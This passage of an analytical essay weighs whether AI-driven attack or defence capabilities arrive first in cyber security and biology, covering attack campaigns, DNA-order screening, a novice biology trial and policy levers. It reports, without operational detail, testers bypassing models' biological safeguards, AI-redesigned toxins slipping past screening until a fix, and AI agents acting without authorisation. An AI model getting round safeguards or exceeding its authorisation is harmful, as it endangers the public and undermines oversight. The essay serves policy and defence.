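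Ee and Kraprayoon compare restricted access to a quarantine, which delays the spread of a disease without curing anyone. China kept Covid-19 out for about two years, but its vaccines were weaker than the Western ones and too few old people took them, so a wave of deaths followed when the restrictions ended. Defenders could waste their head start in the same way. Ee and Kraprayoon describe three kinds of work that would prevent this.

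Triage means deciding whom to help first. One suggestion is to start with firms that already protect many customers, such as cloud providers, and services whose failure would do the most damage, such as water and electricity. Recovery time matters too, because a well-protected power grid might be running again within hours, while a damaged water plant could take days.

Defenders also need usable tools as well as access to a model. A water company can't do much with a chatbot and a list of flaws. It needs software that fits its equipment and that engineers have tested on a copy of its control systems. One American government programme is spending more than $40 million on tools that find and repair flaws in hospital systems, with a simulated hospital for testing them.

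Distribution then means getting the tools to organisations that can't install them on their own. Hospitals, utilities and ports often have old machines and few security staff. These organisations used to be fairly safe because skilled attackers were scarce, but cheap AI removes that protection. Ee and Kraprayoon propose sending engineers to work inside them, at public expense if necessary, because security firms earn little from such small and varied customers.

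The head start is short. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate from past trends that open-weight models have tended to lag the best ones by about eight months. Counting from April 2026, people could by that estimate download a model about as capable as Mythos Preview around December 2026. At the pace of the past half year, open-source projects would make about 800 known repairs in eight months, but reviewers had already confirmed more than 6,000 flaws by November.

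Those figures support the argument that a head start alone isn't enough. They give less support to the remedy, because nobody has yet shown that a government programme can get such tools into thousands of small organisations within months. Restricting access also delays useful products, makes developers' claims harder to check and favours organisations that are already strong. Anthropic has since loosened its restrictions. Drew Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October the company combined Glasswing with a second access programme and created three levels of access. The experts he cites still regarded fixing bugs as the bottleneck.

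Repairs can also exist without reaching the people who need them. The software company Chainguard has collected more than 40,000 findings since June and produced more than 2,000 patches, or repairs ready to install. In The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026), the company says the difficulty was telling people about so many flaws responsibly, never writing the patches. Its first 50 disclosures concerned flaws that the developers had already repaired in their newest versions, sometimes years earlier, without announcing it. People running older versions had no way of knowing they needed to update, and their security scanners didn't warn them.

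### The attacks of autumn 2026

Attackers were using AI before they had an open-weight copy of Mythos. On 31 August an attacker, probably Russian-speaking, used AI to prepare and carry out a campaign against PaperCut, a program that organisations use to manage printing. *Agents Gone Wild*, by GreyNoise, a security company that runs decoy machines to observe attackers, reports 440 compromised systems at 395 organisations in 48 countries. At one point the campaign broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. The attacker stole login details from 280 of the systems and took full control of the wider network in 12 cases.

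Almost half of the victims were in education, probably because schools and universities buy a lot of PaperCut software, and eight were in health or social care. The attacker had a list of countries to avoid, but the AI agents still broke into 20 systems in eight of those countries. *Hackers Use Hundreds of AI Agents to Exploit PaperCut Zero-Days* (Ahmed, 2026) describes the flaws as zero-days, which means that attackers exploited them before a patch existed. If that is right, the defenders had no patch to install in time.

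A team of people could have attacked the same systems, though probably not as quickly. An earlier large campaign also relied on AI. According to Amazon's CJ Moses, a Russian-speaking criminal used ordinary commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. Keeping one exceptional model from the public could not have prevented that, because the attacker did not need it.

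Lake (2026), in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*, describes a wave of disclosures about serious flaws and security incidents in October 2026, a month that security experts named "Black October". The month was less of a victory for attackers than the name suggests, because some incidents came from human error and others from AI agents acting without authorisation. But criminals used AI tools in several incidents, and the history of one pair of flaws shows the race between attack and repair almost day by day.

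The flaws were in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. They were about ten years old, and researchers had found them with the help of AI. Somebody tried to use them on one of Amazon's decoy machines while the few people who knew about them were still keeping them secret. Moses dates the attempt to 17 October, four days before the flaws became public. It came through an anonymising service, so the attacker may have learned of the flaws from a leak or found them independently.

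*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that patches arrived on 21 October and mass activity by attackers began shortly afterwards. By the next day the attempts numbered in the millions, according to *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026). On 26 October the American cyber security agency, which had seen no exploitation five days earlier, confirmed that attackers were exploiting the flaws and gave civilian federal agencies three days to repair their systems.

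Most attempts apparently failed. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* indicates that confirmed damage was still limited, and Kerner (2026), in *PHP2Shell explained*, describes a worldwide rush to install patches. But Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reports 24 compromised firewalls and a break-in at a network linked to the US government. Many servers were also running outdated versions of PHP.

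Here the researchers found the flaws before the first known attack, but attackers exploited them before the patch came out. The patch came out before mass attacks began but did not reach every server in time. Whether defence came first therefore depends on which day you look at.

Attackers can afford to do this with many flaws at once. In November The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) reported that turning known flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system, into 948 working exploits cost $1.2 million, or less than $1,300 each. Old flaws that were once too expensive to exploit are therefore worth an attacker's time if enough machines still have them. Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist quoted by Lake, agrees that attack has become cheaper while defence has not sped up. He thinks this could be temporary, because AI may eventually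 install urgent patches by itself without interrupting a website.

### Faster patches and machine-checked proofs

Large companies are already repairing more security flaws. Microsoft publishes most of its security patches once a month. *Patch Tuesday March 2026* (Bicer, 2026) reports 78 repaired flaws that month, against an average of 93 over the previous year. *Patch Tuesday July 2026* (Bicer, 2026) reports 570 for July. *Microsoft Patch Tuesday July 2026* (Ullrich, 2026) uses a broader count and reports 622, two of which attackers had already exploited. The security firm Palo Alto Networks released more than five times as many patches as usual in one update. Anthropic repaired more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (EconoTimes, 2026).

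These companies can act quickly because they control the code. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for businesses, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. That is about 100 a day, roughly thirty times the rate of known repairs in the open-source programme. The comparison is rough because many companies were using the tool, and the flaws may have been easier to fix. But the companies used a publicly available model weaker than Mythos Preview, so the limits of AI don't explain the slow repairs in open-source projects.

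A patch from Microsoft protects a hospital only after the hospital installs it. Hospitals test updates first because a faulty one can stop equipment from working, and 570 repairs in a month are a lot to test. *Six Months After Mythos, Here's How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (Alspach, 2026) reports, citing security firms, that many companies take weeks or months to install patches and that progress since April has been uneven. An executive at the consulting firm Accenture said that about 80% of worried clients at first wanted only to patch faster, while about 80% now want to rethink their whole approach. One change is to rank flaws by how easily an attacker could reach them. A moderate flaw on a machine open to the internet may need attention before a severe one behind a firewall. AI can also combine several minor flaws into one serious attack, so a severity score alone is a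 poor guide to which flaws to fix first.

A more lasting defence would remove flaws before either side looks for them. One way to do this is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property, such as never reading memory it shouldn't, for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing can only try some inputs. Verification used to be too slow for most software. The proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude wrote proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which contain code that many other programs reuse. A computer can check the proofs, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote them. In some cases Claude first repaired bugs it had found.

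The proofs are narrow in scope. One covers test programs built from a library for a type of computer chip. It shows that these programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, provided they do only one thing at a time. It doesn't cover larger inputs or other kinds of flaw, and a proof about the newest version doesn't protect people running an old one. Still, proofs are the only defence described here that could grow as fast as the discovery of flaws, because a computer can check them, while an expert has to check each suspected flaw.

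### Which side was first

With the four stages of arrival set out separately, the answer changes from one stage to the next.

| Stage | Which side was first | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated in a laboratory | Neither clearly | The same models find flaws, build exploits and write repairs |
| Available to a given group | Selected defenders, for the strongest model | Glasswing partners had it from April, though attackers were already using weaker models |
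| Built into working tools | Defenders at large firms, attackers elsewhere | Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in one version, while the PaperCut campaign hit hundreds of organisations |
| In general use | Attackers are ahead of general repair | Millions of attempts to use the PHP flaws began while many servers were out of date |

As in the phone fraud example, the last row compares attackers' working tools with protection in general use. This is the comparison that matters to a school or a hospital, and it shows that the dangerous capability came first.

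Defenders would probably have done worse without the head start. Mozilla's 271 repairs reached Firefox users before models like Mythos Preview were widely available, and some of Glasswing's partners maintain software that billions of people depend on. Nobody can observe how many attacks this prevented. Early access seems to have been enough to put defenders ahead of attackers at organisations with good engineers and control over their own code. A hospital that buys its software should plan on attackers being ahead for some years. It would gain more from automatic updates, isolated machines and tested backups than from early access to the next model.

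## Biological attack and biological defence

A software company can send a finished fix to millions of machines overnight. Biological protection takes longer because manufacturers have to make every vaccine dose, mask and lamp, regulators often have to approve the design, and workers have to deliver or install the products. Even if a defence is designed before the threat exists, it can therefore reach most people too late.

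Tessa Alexanian, who works on DNA screening at the non-profit IBBIS, pointed out on a Microsoft Research podcast that a biological design can't do harm until somebody makes the protein, virus or microbe. Defenders can put a check at that step, and software has no equally clear place for one. But an attacker might need to succeed only once, while defenders have to protect people everywhere.

### Faster defence or restricted access

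IFP recommends different strategies for cyber security and biology. In cyber security, defenders can use the same AI skills as attackers and put them to work quickly, so speeding up defence may be enough. Parts of biology seem to favour the attacker, and new defences are likely to spread more slowly than the worst pandemics. IFP therefore recommends speeding up biological defences and limiting who can get some dangerous tools. Companies that make DNA to order could help apply those limits by checking both the order and the customer.

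The cyber half of this contrast now looks too optimistic, since attackers in 2026 were exploiting flaws before many schools and hospitals had patched them. But software patches still reach users much faster than vaccines do. A hospital that takes a month to install a patch is slow by software standards, while no new vaccine has ever reached most of the world within a year of its design.

IFP cites nuclear weapons as a precedent for restricting access. In 1960 John F. Kennedy warned that 10, 15 or 20 countries might have them by the end of 1964. Only two more countries developed them in those years, and four have done so since. The comparison is imperfect because bomb material is rare and hard to make, whereas anyone can copy an AI model or a genetic sequence like any other file. The comparison fits DNA suppliers better because they sell a physical product.

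### Screening DNA orders

Biologists routinely order custom DNA online. Most suppliers use software to screen each order for sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins, and check that the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA.

Making this a rule has taken two decades. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that in 2006 an American advisory board recommended concentrating on this step. The US health department issued voluntary guidance in 2010, and in 2024 the White House made screening a condition of federal research money. In 2025 a new administration ordered a stronger replacement. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and takes full effect in October 2027.

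Under the new policy, anyone with federal life-science funding must buy from certified suppliers, and the US standards institute, NIST, will test the screening programs. Only Congress can extend the requirement to privately funded buyers, and two bills that would do so are pending. In June 2026 the heads of the major AI companies and many scientists asked American lawmakers to make screening mandatory, in an open letter reposted by HEAL Security. Mehta and Hopkins expect the European Union to adopt its own mandate in 2027, while British guidance remains voluntary.

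The software is ahead of the rules. When NIST sent the makers of screening programs a blind test, every program caught more than 95% of the known dangerous sequences, as *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* reports. But ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) cites an expert estimate that a fifth of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened. If programs catch 97% of dangerous orders and screen 80% of all orders, they catch about 78% overall. Perfect software would raise that only to 80%, whereas extending today's software to 95% of orders would raise it to 92%. (Real figures would be lower, because dangerous orders would not be spread evenly among suppliers.)

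*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, quotes the Stanford biologist Drew Endy, who welcomes the new US policy on synthetic DNA but notes that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money to do it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considers screening necessary but only one measure among many. She wants more spent on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which also help against natural outbreaks.

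### A fix distributed before publication

Screening programs mostly look for similarity to known dangerous sequences. In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft tested whether AI could get around this screening. AI design tools can rewrite a protein in ways meant to preserve its shape, which largely determines what it does. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this to paraphrasing a sentence. Working only on computers, Horvitz and Wittmann produced thousands of rewritten versions of a known toxin, and the screening software at two large DNA companies let them through.

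The researchers treated the discovery like a serious software flaw. They told a small group of trusted people, including White House officials, and worked with the makers of screening programs, who had a first fix within a week or two. The team then widened the test to 72 harmful proteins so that the fix would work for more than one. Around July 2024, it explained the problem to an international consortium of DNA suppliers and gave them the fix. A preprint followed in December, and *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025) appeared in *Science* in October 2025. Only people whose applications IBBIS has approved can access the most sensitive data and code.

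Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues report in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* that the updated programs caught an average of 97% of the rewritten sequences that looked most likely to work. Nobody made the rewritten toxins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful. A later laboratory study with harmless proteins suggested that the design tools may not yet be able to disguise a protein from the updated programs while keeping it working.

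The fix will also become less effective over time. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) retested the updated programs and found them effective against widely used design tools, but warn that they will fail if AI becomes able to design working proteins that barely resemble natural ones. Programs that predict what a protein does, whatever it looks like, would be a better defence, but none is ready for use. Google DeepMind has built a watermark for proteins designed with AI, which NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes as a proof of concept. James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience, who worked on the original study, would like it repeated every six months.

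Here people deliberately put the protective step first, but only in a limited sense. The design tools were already public, so somebody else could have found the same weakness earlier. The team controlled only the order of the fix and the announcement. A handful of companies write the main screening programs and about 40 organisations belong to the suppliers' consortium, so this was easier than in Project Glasswing, where thousands of volunteers had to make the repairs.

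### How long the other defences take

Screening is meant to stop an attacker from getting the material. The other defences limit the harm after a pathogen (a disease-causing organism) has begun to spread. In 2002, Bostrom wanted most of them to arrive early. The table shows roughly how long each has taken, based mainly on American experience and the Covid-19 pandemic.

| Defence | Starting point | Later milestone | Time between them |
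|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | Official recommendation, 2006 | US rule for federally funded buyers in full force, October 2027 | 21 years |
| Wastewater monitoring | US national network begins, September 2020 | Network covers more than a third of Americans, 2024 | About 4 years |
| Protective masks | Shortage begins, early 2020 | US regulator advises hospitals to stop reusing disposable masks, April 2021 | Just over a year |
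| Germicidal ultraviolet light | Trials in American schools, around 1940 | General use in public buildings | Not reached after more than 80 years |
| Fast vaccine platforms | Covid-19 vaccine designed, January 2020 | About half the world has had a first course, end of 2021 | Almost 2 years |

These periods begin and end at different stages, so they can't be ranked. They do show that the lack of a working design rarely delayed protection.

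**Monitoring.** Infected people shed the pathogen's genetic material into sewage, sometimes before they feel ill. Most wastewater programmes test only for pathogens chosen in advance, so they would probably miss a new one. Reading all the genetic material in a sample could reveal an unfamiliar pathogen, but it costs more and the results are harder to interpret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) concludes that the American system is structurally unable to detect and respond to certain kinds of threat. As of 2026, broad monitoring works in some places but is far from widespread.

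**Protective equipment.** Good masks need no new science and work against any airborne pathogen, even an unidentified one, but it is difficult to have enough of them. Early in 2020, the US national stockpile held about 1% of the masks that officials thought health workers would need in a year of severe pandemic. Factories can raise production within months, so protective equipment suits IFP's proposal to start a build-up when an early version of an AI model shows signs of dangerous biological skill. If open-weight models trail the best models by about eight months, as Ee and Kraprayoon estimate, there would be time to stockpile equipment but not to refit buildings.

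Ordinary germicidal ultraviolet lamps kill airborne microbes but can burn skin and eyes, so installers point them at the air above people's heads. Around 1940, such lamps greatly reduced the spread of measles in schools near Philadelphia. Later trials elsewhere were disappointing, probably because children also met in places without lamps. Lamps that emit far-UVC, a shorter wavelength that barely penetrates skin, could shine on a whole room. Far-UVC has killed most airborne microbes in room-sized tests, but there is much less evidence about how many infections it prevents in ordinary buildings. Even with that evidence, owners would have to fit lamps in millions of rooms, which would probably take well over a decade without a large public programme.

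A **vaccine platform** is a method of making vaccines in which developers change the part specific to one pathogen and keep the rest. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. Trials, manufacturing and approval took another 11 months, even with the money and advance orders of Operation Warp Speed. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a first dose. Governments and vaccine developers have since set a target of 100 days from identifying a threat to having a vaccine ready for approval. In August 2025, however, the US health department cancelled 22 vaccine projects, worth almost $500 million, that were based on the same technology as Moderna's vaccine.

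Unlike the other defences, a vaccine normally comes after the pathogen, because developers need to know which pathogen to target. Its value depends on how far the disease has spread by the time it is ready. Suppose 100 people are infected and the number doubles every five days. After 100 days, about 100 million people will have been infected. If masks and cleaner air slow the doubling time to ten days, the number after 100 days is about 100,000. With a five-day doubling time, monitoring that detects the outbreak at 1,000 infections instead of 32,000 gives developers another 25 days. Whether a quickly developed vaccine arrives in time can therefore depend on slower-to-build defences that were installed beforehand.

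### How much AI helps an attacker

AI companies began to add biological safeguards in 2025 without proof that they were necessary. In May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its third level of precautions, including filters that block dangerous answers, because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to make biological weapons. In July OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT Agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 noted that several companies had released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out this kind of help.

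Government testers found that the safeguards were improving but could still be bypassed. In December 2025 AISI compared two models released six months apart. Its experts took about ten minutes to find a general way around the first model's biological safeguards and more than seven hours to find one for the second model. They had found such a method for every system they tested. Such safeguards also offer little protection on an open-weight model, because anyone who runs it can remove them.

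The best public evidence on practical help comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that imitate making a virus, using a harmless one. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 with the safety filters switched off. Nobody taught either group how to do the work.

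Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the main sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and practised forecasters had expected 27% and 12%. The models beat experts on many written biology tests but were evidently much less useful to beginners in the laboratory. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

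Too few people finished for the result to be informative about modest effects. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. People with AI got further on most of the individual steps, and a statistical model that combined all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from about a quarter less likely to 2.6 times as likely. Mid-2025 models are therefore unlikely to have transformed what beginners could do, but they could have doubled beginners' chances of success on a typical task.

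Many biologists argue that laboratory skill is the real obstacle, because much of it comes only from practice. The trial partly supports them. However, 55% of the people without AI managed to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had thought would be hard to learn without a teacher. Some skills may therefore be weaker barriers than experts think. Automated laboratories could also reduce the need for these skills.

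The trial is not a good guide to the worst case. The work was easier than in real life because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join all the steps into one project. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never showed the models a picture of their work. A trained biologist might gain more. Models have also improved greatly since August 2025, and nobody has published a trial of the same size with the models of late 2026.

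The companies therefore seem to have taken precautions before the danger arrived, at least where beginners are concerned. Acting early means that filters sometimes refuse legitimate scientists, but adding them after a successful attack would be much worse.

### What would settle the order

There is no public sign that AI has yet enabled a beginner to make a dangerous pathogen, but how long that will remain true is unknown. Broad monitoring and germicidal light are years from general use. If AI does eventually give beginners that ability, there is probably about an 80% chance that it will do so before both defences are in general use. This estimate is a judgement based on how slowly the defences have spread, and a forecaster who expects laboratory skill to remain a barrier for decades could reasonably choose a much lower figure.

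Larger and more frequent laboratory trials would narrow the uncertainty most. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as in 2025, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. It should use current models and include a group with some scientific training, because results may differ for them. Repeating the trial every year would show whether the gap between written tests and practical work is closing.

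DNA screening already has measurable targets. The funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic surprise tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, 2026). Both targets depend on an agreed definition of a dangerous sequence, and *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern* proposed the first standard only in 2026. Before then, four screening systems agreed on just over 80% of 1.1 million test sequences.

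For the remaining defences, the useful numbers measure delivery. A health ministry can count how many masks it has in its warehouses per health worker. It can run a drill in which an unfamiliar but harmless sequence is added to the sewage, and count the days until the first alarm. It can also time how long a factory takes to turn a new vaccine design into a million doses. With those three figures, the ministry would know how much warning it needs, even without a forecast of when AI will make an attack easier.

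## Changing the order

Suppose again that a dangerous capability has a mean arrival date of 2030 and a protective one 2032, each with a standard deviation of four years. A foundation could pay for work to bring the protective capability forward. The benefit depends on how closely the two dates are correlated, according to the formula for two uncertain dates. In the table, exposure is the time the danger exists without the protection, and is zero when the protection comes first.

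| Protective capability brought forward by | Comes first, independent dates | Average exposure, independent dates | Comes first, correlation 0.9 | Average exposure, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36% | 3.4 years | 13% | 2.1 years |
| 1 year | 43% | 2.8 years | 29% | 1.3 years |
| 2 years | 50% | 2.3 years | 50% | 0.7 years |
| 3 years | 57% | 1.8 years | 71% | 0.3 years |

Bringing the protective capability forward by a year more than doubles its chance of coming first if the two dates have a correlation of 0.9, but adds only seven percentage points if they are independent. Even with independent dates, the year reduces average exposure by about seven months, because it also shortens the gaps that it fails to close. The reduction is almost ten months for the correlated pair. A foundation that looked only at the order might miss this benefit and decide that money spent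 on an independent pair would be wasted.

Delaying the dangerous capability by a year has the same effect on the gap between the two as bringing the protective one forward by a year. Delaying both by a year changes nothing, unless some protective work can continue during the delay. For example, a one-year halt to training larger AI models would also hold up any defence that needs a larger model, but electricians could keep fitting germicidal lamps. The effect of a general slowdown on the order therefore depends on how much protective work continues while it lasts.

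### When timing can be influenced

In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) try to make Bostrom's idea usable by people who write regulations and research budgets. Their main example is low-emission technology. Governments paid to make solar power cheap sooner, rather than waiting to see whether it would become cheap before climate change did serious damage.

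The framework separates technologies that increase a risk from those that reduce it, and divides the second group into three kinds. A safety technology changes the risky technology itself, as carbon capture does to a power station. A defensive technology limits the harm without changing the risky technology, and a substitute provides the same benefit with less risk. In AI, an alignment method is a safety technology, and a tool that detects imitated voices is a defensive one. A substitute might be a narrow model that reads X-rays but can't write code.

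Sandberg's chapter *Differential Technology Development* explains why early support for solar power had such a large effect. The price of solar modules has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total ever shipped. Ten doublings at that rate cut the price by almost 90%. Lower prices attract new buyers, whose purchases lower the price again, so a subsidy can start a process that later continues without it. LED bulbs in India followed a similar course. EEIST (2021) reports that annual sales there rose from 3 million in 2012 to 670 million in 2018, while prices fell by 85%.

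The analogy is weaker for most protective capabilities in AI. People adopt solar power once it is cheap because it lowers their electricity bills, but a better alignment method brings no similar saving. People may also respond to a safer technology by using more of it. IPCC's *Innovation, technology development and transfer* warns that such rebound effects can shrink the savings from efficient technology or even raise emissions. Similarly, a company with a better-behaved model may put it to riskier uses. Finally, solar power still helps if it arrives late, because climate damage builds up gradually, but a protection against a single irreversible step doesn't help if it arrives after that step.

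Sandbrink and colleagues say the approach can be used only if people can foresee what a technology will do and influence when it arrives. They find that both are sometimes possible. But foresight can fail badly. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that don't reflect radar, and military censors saw no reason to keep his work secret. American engineers translated his book and used it to design a stealth bomber. Sandberg expects foresight to work better when the danger comes from a technology's defining feature, such as the energy released by a nuclear bomb, or when the technology improves in small steps. Even then, people may disagree about which side a technology helps, as Nielsen's examples showed.

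Timing is easiest to influence in a neglected field that mainly lacks money. It also helps if the protective technology acts directly on the problem. Sandberg considers general-purpose technologies the hardest case because their effects are mixed and difficult to predict. AI is a general-purpose technology, so the approach is hard to apply to it.

IFP is more hopeful, arguing that AI is unusually *path-dependent*, meaning that early events strongly affect what comes later. AI improves fastest where it has plentiful data and few practical obstacles, so an intervention that changes those starting conditions "could flip the ordering" of attack and defence. Path dependence does occur elsewhere, since the technology that arrives first tends to attract the investors, set the standards and shape the regulations. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If they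 had come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas. But IFP gives no case of a small intervention that reversed an order in AI. Its precedents, such as wartime secrecy about nuclear fission, were large government programmes.

### Money, data and computing power

A promise to buy can speed up a technology as much as a grant, because a company that doubts anyone will want its product won't build a factory early. In 2020 Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for Covid-19 vaccines, paid for trials and manufacturing at the same time and ordered hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knew which vaccines worked. Pfizer took no development money from the programme, only an order for 100 million doses worth $1.95 billion. IFP puts development at nine months, more than ten times as fast as usual, though the figure varies with the vaccine and the starting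 point. It also credits faster regulation, so the orders were only part of the reason.

Money works best when much of the work is already done. The vaccine makers could draw on decades of mRNA research, but alignment researchers have no comparable shared foundation to build on. A government also can't order "reliable alignment methods" until someone writes a test that the methods must pass. Sandberg also warns against using the Manhattan Project or the Moon landings as models, because each took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget during an arms race.

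Data sets and benchmarks are much cheaper. AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from a public archive that biologists had been filling since 1971, and a contest held every two years showed how well such systems were doing. Without the archive, AI would probably have gained this ability years later. IFP believes that government agencies and universities hold many more useful scientific data sets, unreleased because of old regulations or because releasing them isn't profitable. Cyber defence lacks a good measure of how well AI systems repair software flaws, and a benchmark would give developers a score to improve. Such data often help attackers as well as defenders. A model trained on repaired software flaws also learns what flaws look like, and an archive of dangerous viruses could be used to train an attacker's model as well as a screening program.

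Shifting computing power from capabilities to safety is an unusually effective way to change the order because safety work uses so little of it. Suppose a company spends 5% of its computing on alignment and 95% on capabilities, and expects a dangerous system in three years and adequate alignment methods in five. Moving five percentage points to alignment doubles its share but cuts the capabilities share by only about a twentieth. If research speeds up in proportion to computing, the methods arrive in 2.5 years and the dangerous system in 3.2, so the order changes. But if half of the alignment work consists of thinking and checking that more computing can't speed up, the methods take 3.75 years and still arrive after the dangerous system.

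Companies can also take such promises back. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on aligning superintelligence. It disbanded the team less than a year later, and Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, said when he left that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. A reserve of computing power is more reliable if an outsider can see the monthly figures. Early access to new models, as in Project Glasswing, is easier to check because the defenders know whether they have it.

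### Using the time before a capability spreads

Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* starts by observing that the best model at any moment costs more than the last one, but the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability drops quickly. A task that needs one of the world's largest computing clusters may run on a good gaming chip a couple of years later. Toner compares this to bomb-makers needing less and less uranium every year. Inspectors would at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large garden.

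She therefore doubts that anyone can permanently deny attackers a fixed capability, and wants to make the most of the adaptation buffer. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open release, which moves its end later. Forecasters and testers can spot a capability before it arrives, which in effect moves the buffer's beginning earlier. With a buffer of eight months and six months' warning, a health ministry has 14 months to stockpile masks.

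Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) make the same case more generally in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. Controlling which AI systems exist and how they spread becomes harder as more developers appear, and it blocks good uses along with bad ones. They urge governments to reduce the harm a capability does at a given level of spread.

Toner names several ways this could fail. The buffer may end before defences are ready, or somebody may find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. If AI advances very fast, several threats may arrive at once. She is also much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control, since people have no experience of adapting to that.

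Defenders can also gain time by adopting what already exists. In 2025 IFP advised against paying to prove the security of all critical software, because the proofs were then extremely expensive and better models might suddenly make them cheap. It suggested that governments first speed up procurement, so that agencies could buy quickly when that happened. The advice looks good after Claude's proofs for 123 software libraries in October 2026. However, a safeguard can be officially adopted without being used in practice. In the 1960s the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with locks against unauthorised use. Sandberg reports that resentful officers delayed the locks for years and may have set the codes to all zeros.

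### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Users can remove the safety filters from an open-weight model, so its developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model itself. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, by removing material about cyberattacks from its training. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. That is still well above the previous model's score of 33%.

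Moonshot therefore gave up 9.5 points of a 57.5-point improvement, or about a sixth. If hacking skill rose steadily from one model to the next, the filtering delayed it by about a sixth of the time between them. The rest of the improvement presumably came from general skill at programming and at working through long tasks, which no company would remove. Filtering is still an easy way to get that delay, and a rare example of a company making its own product worse at something to limit misuse. But anyone who downloads the model can train it further on the missing material, and the filtering also makes the model less useful to defenders. Filtering should work better where the danger depends on specialised facts, as in parts of biology, than where it depends on skills that customers pay for.

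### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has made the best-known attempt to turn such methods into a movement. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) calls it "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He wants people to build technologies that are more useful for protection than for attack and that don't require trust in a central authority, such as air filters, open-source vaccines and secure software. He argues that a central authority may itself be the danger, pointing to the possibility that government-funded research on viruses started the Covid-19 pandemic. Where defence is easy, people have less need of a powerful protector. Investors have taken up the idea, and 80,000 Hours reports that the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First launched a programme for defensive companies.

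Buterin found the objection from people who work on AI safety most compelling. They argued that building defences might be enough with fifty years to prepare, but that if AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, somebody also has to slow down the dangerous side. His original 2023 essay had not proposed a way to do that.

He would start with legal liability, mainly for those who use AI but also for those who build it or offer it as a service. He would even consider making the owners of equipment liable if an AI hacks it and causes a catastrophe, which would give every hospital and power company a reason to improve its security. If liability isn't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips could stop working unless three international bodies signed a permission every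 week, and no one could authorise one machine without authorising all of them. He thinks a year of emergency effort could be worth a hundred years of complacent work. That is the strongest case for a short delay, though it depends on people making the effort.

### Rules that make the dangerous step wait

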